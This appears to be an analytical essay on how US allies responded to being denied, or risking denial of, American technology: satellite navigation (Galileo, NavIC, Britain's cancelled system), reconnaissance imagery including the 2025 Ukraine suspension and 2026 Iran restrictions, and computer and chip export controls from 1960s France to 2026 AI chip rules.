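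The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011) requires the two systems' signals to be *compatible*, so that neither system unacceptably degrades the other. The signals should also be *interoperable* for non-military users, which the agreement defines as a receiver using satellites from both systems to get a position at least as good as either system could give alone.

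To make this work, the two sides agreed to use the same basic form of civil signal, align their maps of the Earth as closely as possible to one international reference, and broadcast the difference between their clocks. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a small mismatch between the clocks would throw off any position calculated with satellites from both systems.

Both governments intended to prevent hostile use of satellite navigation while preserving service outside areas of fighting. Their signals had to meet criteria in separate technical documents. A side that wants to change its signal must notify the other, which has three months to raise security or interference concerns. In effect, Europe got a system that the United States could not switch off but could still jam locally in a war.

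The United States and Europe each agreed not to restrict access to their open civil services "except for reasons of national security", and the United States would presumably give that reason if it wanted to cut off GPS. The exception mattered less to Europe once it had its own satellites on the way.

Having more than one system improved the service for ordinary users. The European Commission had argued in 1999 that GPS and Galileo could back each other up, and that more satellites would help in cities, where buildings block much of the sky. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* explains that one receiver can use satellites from any combination of the systems. Phones, including the iPhone, now support Galileo alongside Russian, Chinese and Japanese systems, according to The EurAsian Times' *Backstabbed During Pakistan War, India 'Ditches' US GPS*. Most people with a recent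 phone use several systems without knowing it, and Americans benefit from the European satellites, which their government once thought pointless.

### What Galileo cost

In November 2000 the European Commission expected Galileo to cost €3.3 billion and to begin commercial operation in 2008. It told governments that the system would need no public subsidy after 2007, because a private company would help pay for the satellites and recover its money from users.

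That was optimistic, because the main competitor, GPS, was free. Talks with the private sector stalled in early 2007, and the public took over the cost. The European Court of Auditors found that officials had prepared the partnership badly and were trying to negotiate an unrealistic deal. Member states had delayed decisions in order to protect their own industries, and the Commission had not provided adequate leadership. The cost of the development phase alone had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion, and the phase was five years late.

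By then the whole programme was €2.25 billion, or about two-thirds, over its 2000 estimate, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. Later reports give different totals. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* gives auditors' figures of US$11 billion against an original US$5 billion. Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget, 13 years behind schedule* gives the French Court of Auditors' figure of US$14.2 billion. These totals may cover different periods or costs, but on either figure Europe paid more than twice what it had planned.

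Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, began its first services in 2016 with an incomplete constellation. That was eight years behind the initial plan and 22 years after the Commission's first proposal. The United States could have withdrawn the civil GPS signal at any time in those 22 years, and an unfinished Galileo would not have helped.

### Did an American refusal lead India to build NavIC?

India planned seven satellites for its navigation system, NavIC, to cover the country and an area up to 1,500 kilometres beyond its borders. The evidence is poor for the popular story that India decided to build NavIC after the United States refused its forces GPS during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. If true, the story would be a clear example of a cutoff causing a country to build its own system.

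Accounts differ on what Washington refused India. The Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, writes that Washington turned down the Indian armed forces' request for GPS access. The Federal's *Indian Army looks beyond US-owned GPS that ditched it in Kargil war* says India wanted GPS data for the region. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) says the data would have revealed the locations of Pakistani troops.

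GPS can't do that, because its satellites only broadcast signals and don't observe the ground for users. Indian soldiers also didn't need permission to use the civil signal. Anyone with a receiver could pick it up, although Selective Availability still made it less accurate in 1999. If there was a refusal, it more plausibly concerned the encrypted military signal or the equipment to use it.

When a member of the public asked about the story, Ajey Lele, a retired air force officer at an Indian defence research institute, found no official information in open sources about any such denial, only a few references in the media (Lele, 2016). In its 2002 note, the State Department acknowledged contingency plans to deny GPS to adversaries in specific areas of conflict, but added that "to date this has never been done". The State Department is an interested party, and its statement would not rule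 out a private refusal to share the military signal, but it does contradict the idea that the United States switched off GPS over Kargil.

The timing also makes the story less plausible. The Indian government approved the project in 2006, seven years after the war. Lele dates the start of development to around 2010, and the first satellite went up in July 2013. Some officials may well have remembered Kargil as a reason for self-reliance, and that belief could have influenced policy whether or not it was true. But even without Kargil, India had a simpler motive, which was to keep its armed forces from depending on foreign signals.

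NavIC is now a warning that a country can build its own system and then struggle to keep it working. The system was meant to reduce dependence on other countries, but its early satellites used Swiss atomic clocks, some of which failed. India lost a replacement satellite in 2017 when the heat shield did not come off, and another satellite failed in 2025. ThePrint reported that a minister had told the Indian parliament that only four of the 11 satellites could provide positioning. In 2026 another clock stopped, leaving three that could, and a receiver needs at least four. Lele told ThePrint that India's military still relied on GPS and on GLONASS, the Russian system.

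### Why Britain gave up

Britain lost access to a secure navigation service run by its European allies, not by the United States. It had put £1.2 billion into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and a company in Surrey built the navigation payloads for all 34 satellites. During the Brexit negotiations, the European Commission cited security grounds and barred British industry from further work on the programme. Reaction's *Britain's 400 million satellite gamble in trouble* reports that the EU was willing to let Britain use the encrypted service but not help develop it. Britain refused those terms, and Prime Minister Theresa May announced in December 2018 that it would not be in the country's security interests to use the secure elements without being fully involved in developing them.

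Galileo's open signal remained free to anyone, so British phones were unaffected. FLYER's *UK stance on satellite positioning criticised* notes that Britain did lose access to EGNOS, so pilots there could no longer use a type of satellite-guided landing approach that depends on EGNOS corrections.

In 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to study building its own satellite navigation system. Ministers told Parliament that the system could cost £3–5 billion over ten years. The University of Sussex's *Academics propose UK alternative to Galileo at just 3% of the cost* put the cost at about £7 billion, when the UK's annual space budget was £370 million. By March 2020 the programme had spent roughly £45.5 million, and concerns about cost had delayed it. UK Defence Journal's *Britain appears to step away from home built satellite navigation system* says that officials were pressing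 ministers to cancel it.

The UK government ended the programme that September. *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* (2020) said that a Cabinet Office study had recommended examining more options so that any system would give value for money. A successor programme would consider satellites in different orbits and ways to share services and costs with allies. The announcement also cited an estimate that a sustained loss of satellite navigation would cost Britain £1 billion a day.

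On those figures, a £5 billion system would pay for itself by preventing five days of complete loss, ignoring its running costs. But if the US withdrew GPS, that alone would not cause a complete loss, because civil users would still have Galileo's open signal. Widespread jamming might block both GPS and Galileo, but it could block a British system too. The money would mainly have bought the armed forces a second secure signal in case the US refused them its own.

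British ministers thought losing access to GPS was very unlikely. *Defence Space*, a 2022 report by the House of Commons Defence Committee, quotes the armed forces minister calling a sovereign system "a nice to have" and saying Britain would be in "a very, very extraordinary place" if the United States denied it GPS. One academic witness told the committee that there wasn't necessarily a gap to fill. Airbus, which might have hoped for some of the work, replied that relying on one foreign system surely raised the risk.

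The committee criticised the government for complacency and said that the successor programme seemed to have "disappeared without a trace". Britain has since turned to cheaper, ground-based protection. techUK's *Government response to Lords highlights key priorities in satellite services* describes a National Timing Centre, a network of land-based radio navigation transmitters called eLoran, and equipment to detect jamming and false signals.

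## What did allies do about depending on American satellite images?

The United States can easily withhold its satellite images from one country, which it can't do with the civil GPS signal. A reconnaissance satellite sends its images to ground stations that its operator controls, and the operator decides who sees them. Israel, France, Japan and Germany launched their own reconnaissance satellites between 1988 and 2006. More governments looked to buy alternatives after March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for several days and closed Ukrainian accounts on a portal for commercial satellite images.

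### How the United States can withhold images

Washington can refuse to share pictures from its own spy satellites, or share only some. The KH-11 spy satellite was first launched in December 1976, and Seymour Hersh's *The Samson Option* (1991) reports that the Carter administration let even Britain see the images only case by case. In March 1979 Carter agreed to give Israel pictures of troop movements and other threats, but only up to 100 miles inside its neighbours' borders. An ally that gets only some of the pictures can't easily tell what is missing, or whether they were chosen to support an American argument.

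Private companies need a federal licence to operate an imaging satellite from the United States. Many of those licences give the government *shutter control*, the power to order a company to stop collecting or distributing pictures of an area. Under the current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), such an order is called a limited-operations directive. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decides whether to impose one, and the Commerce Secretary issues it. The rule mentions foreign policy interests as well as national security, so an order could have purposes other than hiding troops.

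The rule sorts companies into three tiers according to what their competitors sell. If foreign firms already offer substantially the same data, the American company goes into Tier 1, and its licence doesn't require it to obey these directives. Companies in Tiers 2 and 3 must obey them, because customers can't get equivalent data outside the American licensing system. Foreign competition therefore reduces Washington's legal power over American companies. Only data that private customers can readily obtain counts, so a commercial satellite run by Europe's Airbus could help move an American rival into Tier 1, but a French spy satellite could not.

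The American government has never formally invoked shutter control, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). It has used easier ways to restrict images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Officials can also ask companies to withhold images. Planet and Vantor, two of the biggest American imaging companies, have contracts with American intelligence agencies, as Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) points out, so they have good reason to cooperate.

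The US government also buys images from these companies and shares them with friendly governments through an online portal. An administrator can close one country's accounts on the portal without affecting other countries' access.

### Four allies that built their own

Each of these programmes has a popular origin story in which an ally built satellites because of an American refusal or a crisis that exposed its dependence on Washington. Some of these stories are more accurate than others.

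| State and system | Decision to build | First launch | Regular or full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Ofeq | Early 1980s | 1988 | 1995, with Ofeq-3 |
| France, Helios | 1986 | 1995 | 1995 |
| Germany, SAR-Lupe | 2001 | 2006 | 2008, with five satellites |
| Japan, Information Gathering Satellites | 1998 | 2003 | 2013, with two optical and two radar satellites |

Israel offers the best evidence that lack of access was one reason allies built their own satellites. In The Jerusalem Post's *Spies in space*, David Ivry, a former commander of the Israeli air force, says the United States ignored a request for satellite images in the late 1970s. Haim Eshed, an officer in military intelligence, studied whether Israel could build its own satellite and concluded that it could. According to Katz and Bohbot's *The weapon wizards*, several officials opposed his plan but began to change their minds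 when the CIA put new limits on the images it gave Israel. Meir Amit, who had run both military intelligence and the Mossad, complained that feeding on other people's crumbs was "very uncomfortable".

Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted the satellite, and they had another reason to want it. Israel's peace treaty with Egypt required it to return the Sinai peninsula and stop flying reconnaissance aircraft there. Israel therefore needed a new way to watch the Egyptian army, whether or not Washington was generous with its images. Still, this case offers more specific evidence than the other three, because an American restriction won over opponents of the programme.

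Israel also went furthest towards independence. It launches its Ofek satellites on its own rocket, the Shavit. The first two were mainly tests, so Israel didn't get regular pictures until 1995. In March 2023, a Shavit carried the radar satellite Ofek-13 into orbit (Savage, *Israel launches new surveillance satellite*).

The French government approved Helios five years before the 1991 Gulf War, so the war can't explain why France started the programme, although Helios is often presented as a response to it. The war did show French leaders how limited their own intelligence was. Defence minister Pierre Joxe said afterwards that without American intelligence France would have been nearly blind. France's civilian satellite, SPOT, could pick out objects about ten metres across, enough to find an airfield but not to count the aircraft on it. The war probably helped to protect the Helios budget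 and build support for a successor, Helios 2.

Germany is a slightly better example. During the Kosovo war of 1999, German officials complained that their American allies shared satellite pictures slowly and selectively. Two years later the government ordered SAR-Lupe, a set of five small radar satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, which had been a constant problem over Kosovo. But Germany had already agreed in the mid-1990s to develop a radar satellite, Horus, with France, and dropped out largely because of the cost. The war revived that ambition, and SAR-Lupe was cheap enough to survive, at a few hundred million euros.

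Japan decided fastest. North Korea fired a Taepodong rocket over the country on 31 August 1998, and by early November the cabinet had decided to build reconnaissance satellites. The United States had warned Japan that a launch was coming and shared tracking data, and had not refused it anything. But Japanese politicians objected that they could not check what the Americans told them, and the two governments did disagree over whether the rocket was a missile test or a failed satellite launch. Japanese manufacturers also wanted the work, and the government promoted the satellites as useful after earthquakes and floods.

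Japan's new satellites couldn't warn of a missile launch, the need that the Taepodong launch had made most urgent. They can photograph a launch site, but detecting a missile as it takes off requires infrared sensors that watch continuously from much higher orbits. Japan still gets that warning from the United States. It also lost two of its first four satellites when a rocket failed in November 2003, and didn't complete the planned set until nearly 15 years after the Taepodong launch that prompted it.

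### The March 2025 suspension

Ukraine's case was a deliberate cutoff, unlike the June 2026 order on AI models. President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, a few days after a public quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky. On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the United States had also suspended intelligence sharing, which Arab News described as "piling pressure" on Zelensky.

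The suspension also covered images taken by private companies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies imagery to the American government, runs a portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) says that more than 55 partner nations can use it to see unclassified images that the United States has bought. Ukrainian users received notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025).

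Maxar, which supplied many of the pictures, confirmed the suspension on 7 March. American and Ukrainian negotiators met on 11 March, and Washington agreed to resume aid and intelligence sharing. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reported that users began to get their accounts back on 12 March. The intelligence pause had lasted about six days from Ratcliffe's announcement, and the portal had been closed to Ukraine for at least five.

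Ukraine could still buy commercial images. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that the American government had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine, and Maxar said that its other customer programmes were unchanged. But Ukraine lost access to the images on the portal, which American taxpayers had already paid for. It could replace some of them if it had the money and could arrange a contract quickly, which is difficult for an army in the middle of a battle.

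The wider intelligence pause was harder to make up for, because the United States also supplied information from intercepted communications and warnings of Russian missile launches. Soldiers were already feeling the effects by 7 March, according to a Washington Post report summarised in OAIMA's *U.S. Suspends Commercial Satellite Imagery Service to Ukraine* (2025). Russian troops retook most of the Ukrainian-held part of Russia's Kursk region that month, and some Ukrainian officers blamed the pause. The pause may well have led to deaths, but it does not explain the defeat by itself, because Ukraine's supply lines into Kursk were already in serious trouble.

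France said during the pause that it would keep sharing its own intelligence with Kyiv. Ukraine also had a small commercial substitute. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity used public donations to buy the use of a radar satellite from ICEYE, a Finnish company.

Several European governments placed orders in the following months:

- In May 2025 Poland ordered three radar satellites from ICEYE for about €200 million. The first reached orbit that November.
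- In July Planet announced a €240 million contract, with German government funding, for dedicated satellite capacity over Europe.
- In December Germany gave a contract worth about €1.7 billion to a joint venture of ICEYE and the German arms maker Rheinmetall, for radar images.

Poland got its first satellite in about six months because the manufacturer, ICEYE, was already producing radar satellites in series. Germany had waited five years for SAR-Lupe. A government that wants basic satellite imaging no longer has to develop a system from scratch.

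It is less clear how much of this buying the suspension caused. Russia's invasion had already given all these governments reason to want more satellites. Germany's contract with Planet also suggests that Berlin considered at least one American supplier an acceptable risk. CJR reports that foreign governments showed more interest in "sovereign" space systems after the suspension, and that the companies they approached included Vantor, the American firm that was formerly Maxar's imaging business. Some buyers apparently cared more about controlling a satellite themselves than about having a supplier outside American jurisdiction.

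### Withholding during the war with Iran

The United States restricted images again in 2026, this time for a whole region, after it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 6 March Planet, a company that can photograph most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) and CJR. On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the area indefinitely. Planet stopped routinely supplying pictures taken since about 9 March and released them only case by case.

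The space security specialist Victoria Samson said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appeared to be the first restriction over such a large region. The restriction was legally voluntary. Planet described its earlier delay as an independent decision, and Vantor said its limits followed its own long-standing policy. But three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to hold back. *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), Militarnyi's summary of an essay by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, notes that companies whose biggest customer is the US government would find such urging hard to ignore.

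Officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to attack American troops. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources, including its own satellites. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem. He suspected that officials wanted to avoid more embarrassing discoveries, after satellite pictures had helped reporters show that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school and killed 175 people. Lair is probably right about ships and aircraft, which move, but a radar station or fuel depot will still be there after two weeks, so the longer hold may have had some military value.

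The value of withholding American images depended on other suppliers holding back too, and many didn't. Airbus kept selling pictures of battle damage to customers, including American news organisations. Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese companies and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. European firms also filled some of the gap but could not match the near-real-time service of the larger American operators, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026).

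SatNews (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had lifted its restrictions. American attacks on Iran resumed two days later, and Militarnyi described access to Planet's images as only partly restored in late November. By then the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs think the plan could give officials more control over commercial images.

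### What their own satellites gave the allies

None of these programmes ended dependence on the United States, though Israel's came closest. In March 2025 France had been flying military imaging satellites for 30 years and Germany for 18, but together they could not replace the American intelligence Ukraine lost. A few satellites pass over a battlefield a few times a day at best, and that intelligence includes more than pictures. Countries with their own satellites can also depend on others to launch them. Germany launched its SAR-Lupe satellites on Russian rockets and their successors on rockets from the American company SpaceX, which also launched Poland's first ICEYE satellite.

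The satellites have been more useful for checking American claims. French officials have credited Helios with helping them form their own view of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. It let them examine sites that the Americans were describing, though it could not have settled whether Iraq had banned weapons, because satellite images can't show what is inside a building.

The 2026 war provides a better-documented example. The Washington Post used images published by Iranian media to count damage at 15 American military sites. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, says the Post checked 109 of those images against pictures from Sentinel-2, part of the EU's Copernicus programme. The Post found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment, far more than the American government had acknowledged. Sentinel-2's pictures are much less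 sharp than Planet's, but they were good enough to show whether the Iranian images were fake.

Allies have also traded their images. France and Germany agreed in 2002 to swap optical images from Helios 2 for radar images from SAR-Lupe, so each got a kind of image it had not paid to develop. During the Gulf War, the American military bought images from SPOT while Joxe was discovering how much France needed American ones.

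Ownership also changes how American officials must seek restrictions on images. On 26 May 2026 they requested a 24-hour delay in releasing Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 pictures of part of the Gulf of Oman. The request went through a committee of member states, and EU governments approved it on 13 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The decision cited threats to the interests of the EU, its members and their allies. Approval took seven weeks, and the EU published the coordinates and agreed to hold pictures for only one day, whereas Planet had withheld its pictures of a far larger area indefinitely.

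Kelevitch doubts that the Gulf states have achieved even this much, and concludes that they have only changed whom they depend on. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites and decides for itself where to point them, but it built them with ICEYE, so it is now affected by Finland's export policy. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in August with Turkey and Pakistan, which have imaging satellites, but it would depend on their willingness to share images.

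This criticism understates the value of the Emirati system. A Finnish export ban could stop new satellites or spare parts, but the Emirates would keep control of the satellites already in orbit, and Washington could not cut off access to their images. The war did not prompt the programme either, since the first of the five satellites was launched in August 2024. The criticism is fairer for Saudi Arabia, because an ally's satellite is only useful to Riyadh when the ally agrees to point it where Riyadh wants.

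## What happened when allies were denied chips and computers?

The United States has also denied computers to allies, and its allies have restricted supplies to each other. In 1965 Washington refused to license a supercomputer for France's nuclear programme, and a year later France launched a plan to build its own computer industry. In 2019 Japan restricted three materials that South Korea needed to make chips and screens. In January 2025 the US government published limits on AI chip exports that put several NATO members in a restricted tier, but it never enforced them.

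A buyer has longer to react to these refusals than to the loss of a hosted AI model, because its existing machines keep working and it can draw on its stocks. South Korea used that time well for one of the three materials. France's weapons laboratory was still trying to buy an American supercomputer ten years later.

### The supercomputer France couldn't buy

By 1964 France had an atomic bomb and wanted a hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle would not put French nuclear weapons under NATO command, and the United States opposed any national nuclear force outside that command. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) ordered American agencies not to help France develop warheads or the means to deliver them. The ban also covered private sales of equipment, including sales through third parties, that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of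 the French effort.

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, did both civil research and weapons design. It was interested in the large computers that the American companies Control Data and IBM had announced in 1964. According to the historian Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, the US government refused an export licence in May 1965.

In October 1966 the American and French governments compromised. The civil side of France's atomic energy commission (CEA) could buy American supercomputers, but the weapons division still could not. The civil side got a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 the next year. France still exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The refusal may have slowed the work, but French authorities had given hydrogen bomb research little support until 1966, so the missing computer was probably not the main cause of delay.

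De Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, its programme for a national computer industry, in 1966. Its reasons were commercial as well as military, since the American company General Electric had taken control of Machines Bull, the largest French computer maker, in 1964. But the plan did have a connection to the nuclear programme. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the plan's archives, points out that Robert Galley, who ran it, came from the CEA, France's atomic energy commission.

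The French state backed a new private company, CII, with several hundred million francs over its first five years. CII began with American technology, building a Californian computer under licence. Mounier-Kuhn describes its main goal as a range of mid-sized computers for business customers. Plans for a large computer, the P4, remained very vague. Another CII machine, the Iris 80, was roughly equal to the IBM 360/60, announced in 1964.

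The Plan Calcul therefore never seriously tried to build the kind of machine the Americans had refused to sell. Business computers were a reasonable place to start, because that market had more customers. But those customers could easily buy from IBM, and CII had to win them over with a less established product. In 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. Because French users were not short of machines, it was hard to persuade them to buy a French one for the sake of independence.

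The French government had hoped to avoid running CII like a state arsenal, but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer, according to *Plan Calcul*. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European venture called Unidata. France pulled out two years later and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, in which the American company Honeywell had a large stake.

The weapons laboratory had gained little from all this. In a 1975 memorandum, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the French had ordered a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, for nuclear weapons design. Kissinger had told the French that Washington would consider the request sympathetically, and the Pentagon had indicated there would be no problem. But officials elsewhere were reluctant to grant the licence because the 1964 directive and the 1966 compromise still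 applied. IBM was angry because the government had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden.

Some American officials wanted to make the sale conditional on France signing the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought France was extremely unlikely to agree, because the treaty was a much bigger issue than one computer. Denying France the machine hadn't given Washington much leverage either.

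In a May 1976 memorandum, Kissinger recommended that President Gerald Ford allow the sale as an exception. He argued that a refusal would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". The French could also improvise by combining several less advanced American computers they already owned. Ford recorded no decision on the memorandum.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

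On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of three materials:

- hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans the silicon wafers that become chips;
- photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that manufacturers use to print circuit patterns on a wafer;
- fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in display screens.

From 4 July, Japanese exporters needed a licence for each contract instead of a bulk licence covering many shipments. Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted destinations that August, according to EY (2019). The Japanese government said South Korea had not complied with rules meant to stop the resale of strategic goods. The controls were reportedly also linked to a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had used as forced labour during the Second World War.

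South Korea looked very exposed. In the first five months of 2019 it bought $144 million of the three materials from Japan, according to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime history*. That was a tiny amount for an industry that produced about a fifth of the country's exports. Later figures in Asia Business Daily and Daum News' *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board* show that this dependence fell unevenly.

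| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, early 2019 | After the controls | Main change in supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | Down 33 percentage points after one year | More production at home and more purchases from elsewhere, including Taiwan |
| Photoresist | 92% | 84.9% between July 2020 and May 2021 | Some purchases from Belgium |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | Still above 90% after one year | Very little |

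Statistics on this dispute can be confusing because the customs categories include many products that Japan didn't restrict. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) uses these categories and reports that Japan supplied only 21% of South Korea's polyimide imports by value in 2018, and 32% of its hydrogen fluoride.

Hydrogen fluoride was the only material whose trade collapsed. Japan's exports of it to South Korea fell 83.7% by volume between June and July, according to The Japan Times (2019). Japan had already allowed two shipments of photoresist when it approved the first shipment of hydrogen fluoride under the new rules in late August (Kim, 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*).

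Makioka and Zhang compared these exports with Japan's sales of other products and to other countries, to separate the effect of the controls from other changes in trade. They estimate that the controls reduced the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 87.9%. The effect was still large in 2021, when their data end. They found no comparable fall for photoresist or polyimide.

South Korea's chipmakers nevertheless kept their factories running. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, doubled its planned production of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials managed to make hydrogen fluoride gas domestically, according to ETNews. South Korea also bought more hydrogen fluoride from other countries. Japan's exports of it to the United States rose by 94.6%, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that some of this could have gone on to South Korea.

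The outcome was different for photoresist. Japan restricted only the type used with extreme ultraviolet light to make the most advanced chips. South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan jumped in July 2019, probably because buyers were stocking up, then dipped for a few months and recovered. In December, Japan began allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. South Korea also bought more from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture that made the restricted type, so at least part of the new supply probably depended on Japanese technology.

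This kind of purchase protects a buyer from the Japanese government's licensing office, which was South Korea's immediate problem, but it doesn't make the buyer technically independent. Japanese companies also increased production inside South Korea after the controls. Their Korean customers were valuable enough to give them a reason to work around the dispute. South Korea's imports of photoresist and polyimide from Japan rose in 2020, during a boom in the chip industry.

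A political settlement ended the controls. In March 2023 South Korea proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the wartime labourers. Later that month, Japan dropped the special controls on the three materials and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan put South Korea back on its trusted list in July. By then Korean companies had replaced part of the Japanese supply of one material, but the country still depended on Japan for the other two.

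### American rules on AI chips

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. Most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and Greece, faced caps. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country over three years, although governments and companies could qualify for more. A third tier, including China, faced much stricter controls.

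A country could therefore have a defence treaty with the United States and still be in the restricted tier. A Polish data-centre company would have faced limits that a German competitor didn't, even though both countries belong to NATO and the EU single market.

Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government had never enforced it. So Poland and the others never had to find substitutes for the chips. The episode is better evidence that allies can't count on equal treatment than of what they do when supply stops.

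The November rule is mainly aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries because they can't import them. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives in BIS's own units, works out at roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already supplied this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

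A second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. BIS says these countries present a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Thailand is an American treaty ally, but BIS still treats it as a possible route to China.

The rule has two important exemptions:

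- Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- The restriction on serving Chinese companies does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shoppers and social media users see.

The exemption for American companies could make Thailand more dependent on them. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19 could raise* (2026) reported that American cloud companies could gain an advantage over other operators there. An American-owned data centre in Bangkok can get chips without a licence, while a Thai-owned one has to apply for one. If the Thai government wanted to reduce the risk of a cutoff, it would prefer the Thai-owned centre, because Washington could not as easily order its operator to close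 a customer's account.

Other countries could face the same requirement. The Commerce Secretary can add them after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the State Department could again have no formal say in a decision that affects an ally. The government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip controls or a worse status under American export rules. According to BIS's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

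It is too early to know how Thailand will respond. If BIS approves applications quickly, the main effects may be paperwork and higher costs. Repeated refusals would be a much better test of whether a small ally looks for other suppliers.

### How far China has got without American chips

China shows what a very large country can do when restrictions last. Since October 2022, the United States has steadily tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. As a U.S. rival, China can't expect the exceptions and settlements that France and South Korea eventually got. It also has a much larger home market than any middle power.

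The Chinese government started spending on chips before those controls. Its national chip investment fund raised nearly 700 billion yuan, a little under $100 billion, in three rounds between 2014 and 2024. Local governments and companies have spent more. Huawei now designs Ascend AI chips, which Chinese developers use to run some of their models. But Chinese factories have to make advanced chips without the best lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which it can't export to China.

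The remaining gap is large. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This compares two sites, not the two countries' total capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

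Chinese companies have also kept looking for American chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that the November rule would hurt those that train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. These companies would have less reason to go abroad if Huawei could supply enough chips of adequate quality. The money has still bought China something valuable, since Washington can't stop it from making its own chips, even if they are scarcer and less efficient.

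### Why some substitutes worked

South Korea had a head start with hydrogen fluoride because other countries already produced it and Korean companies had relevant expertise. It had fewer alternatives for photoresist because Japan made around 90% of the world's supply. France had even less choice in 1965, because both companies whose large machines interested the CEA were American and needed licences from the US government. Most allied AI projects today depend on Nvidia, and AMD would be a poor alternative for an ally refused AI chips because it is also American and would need licences from the same government.

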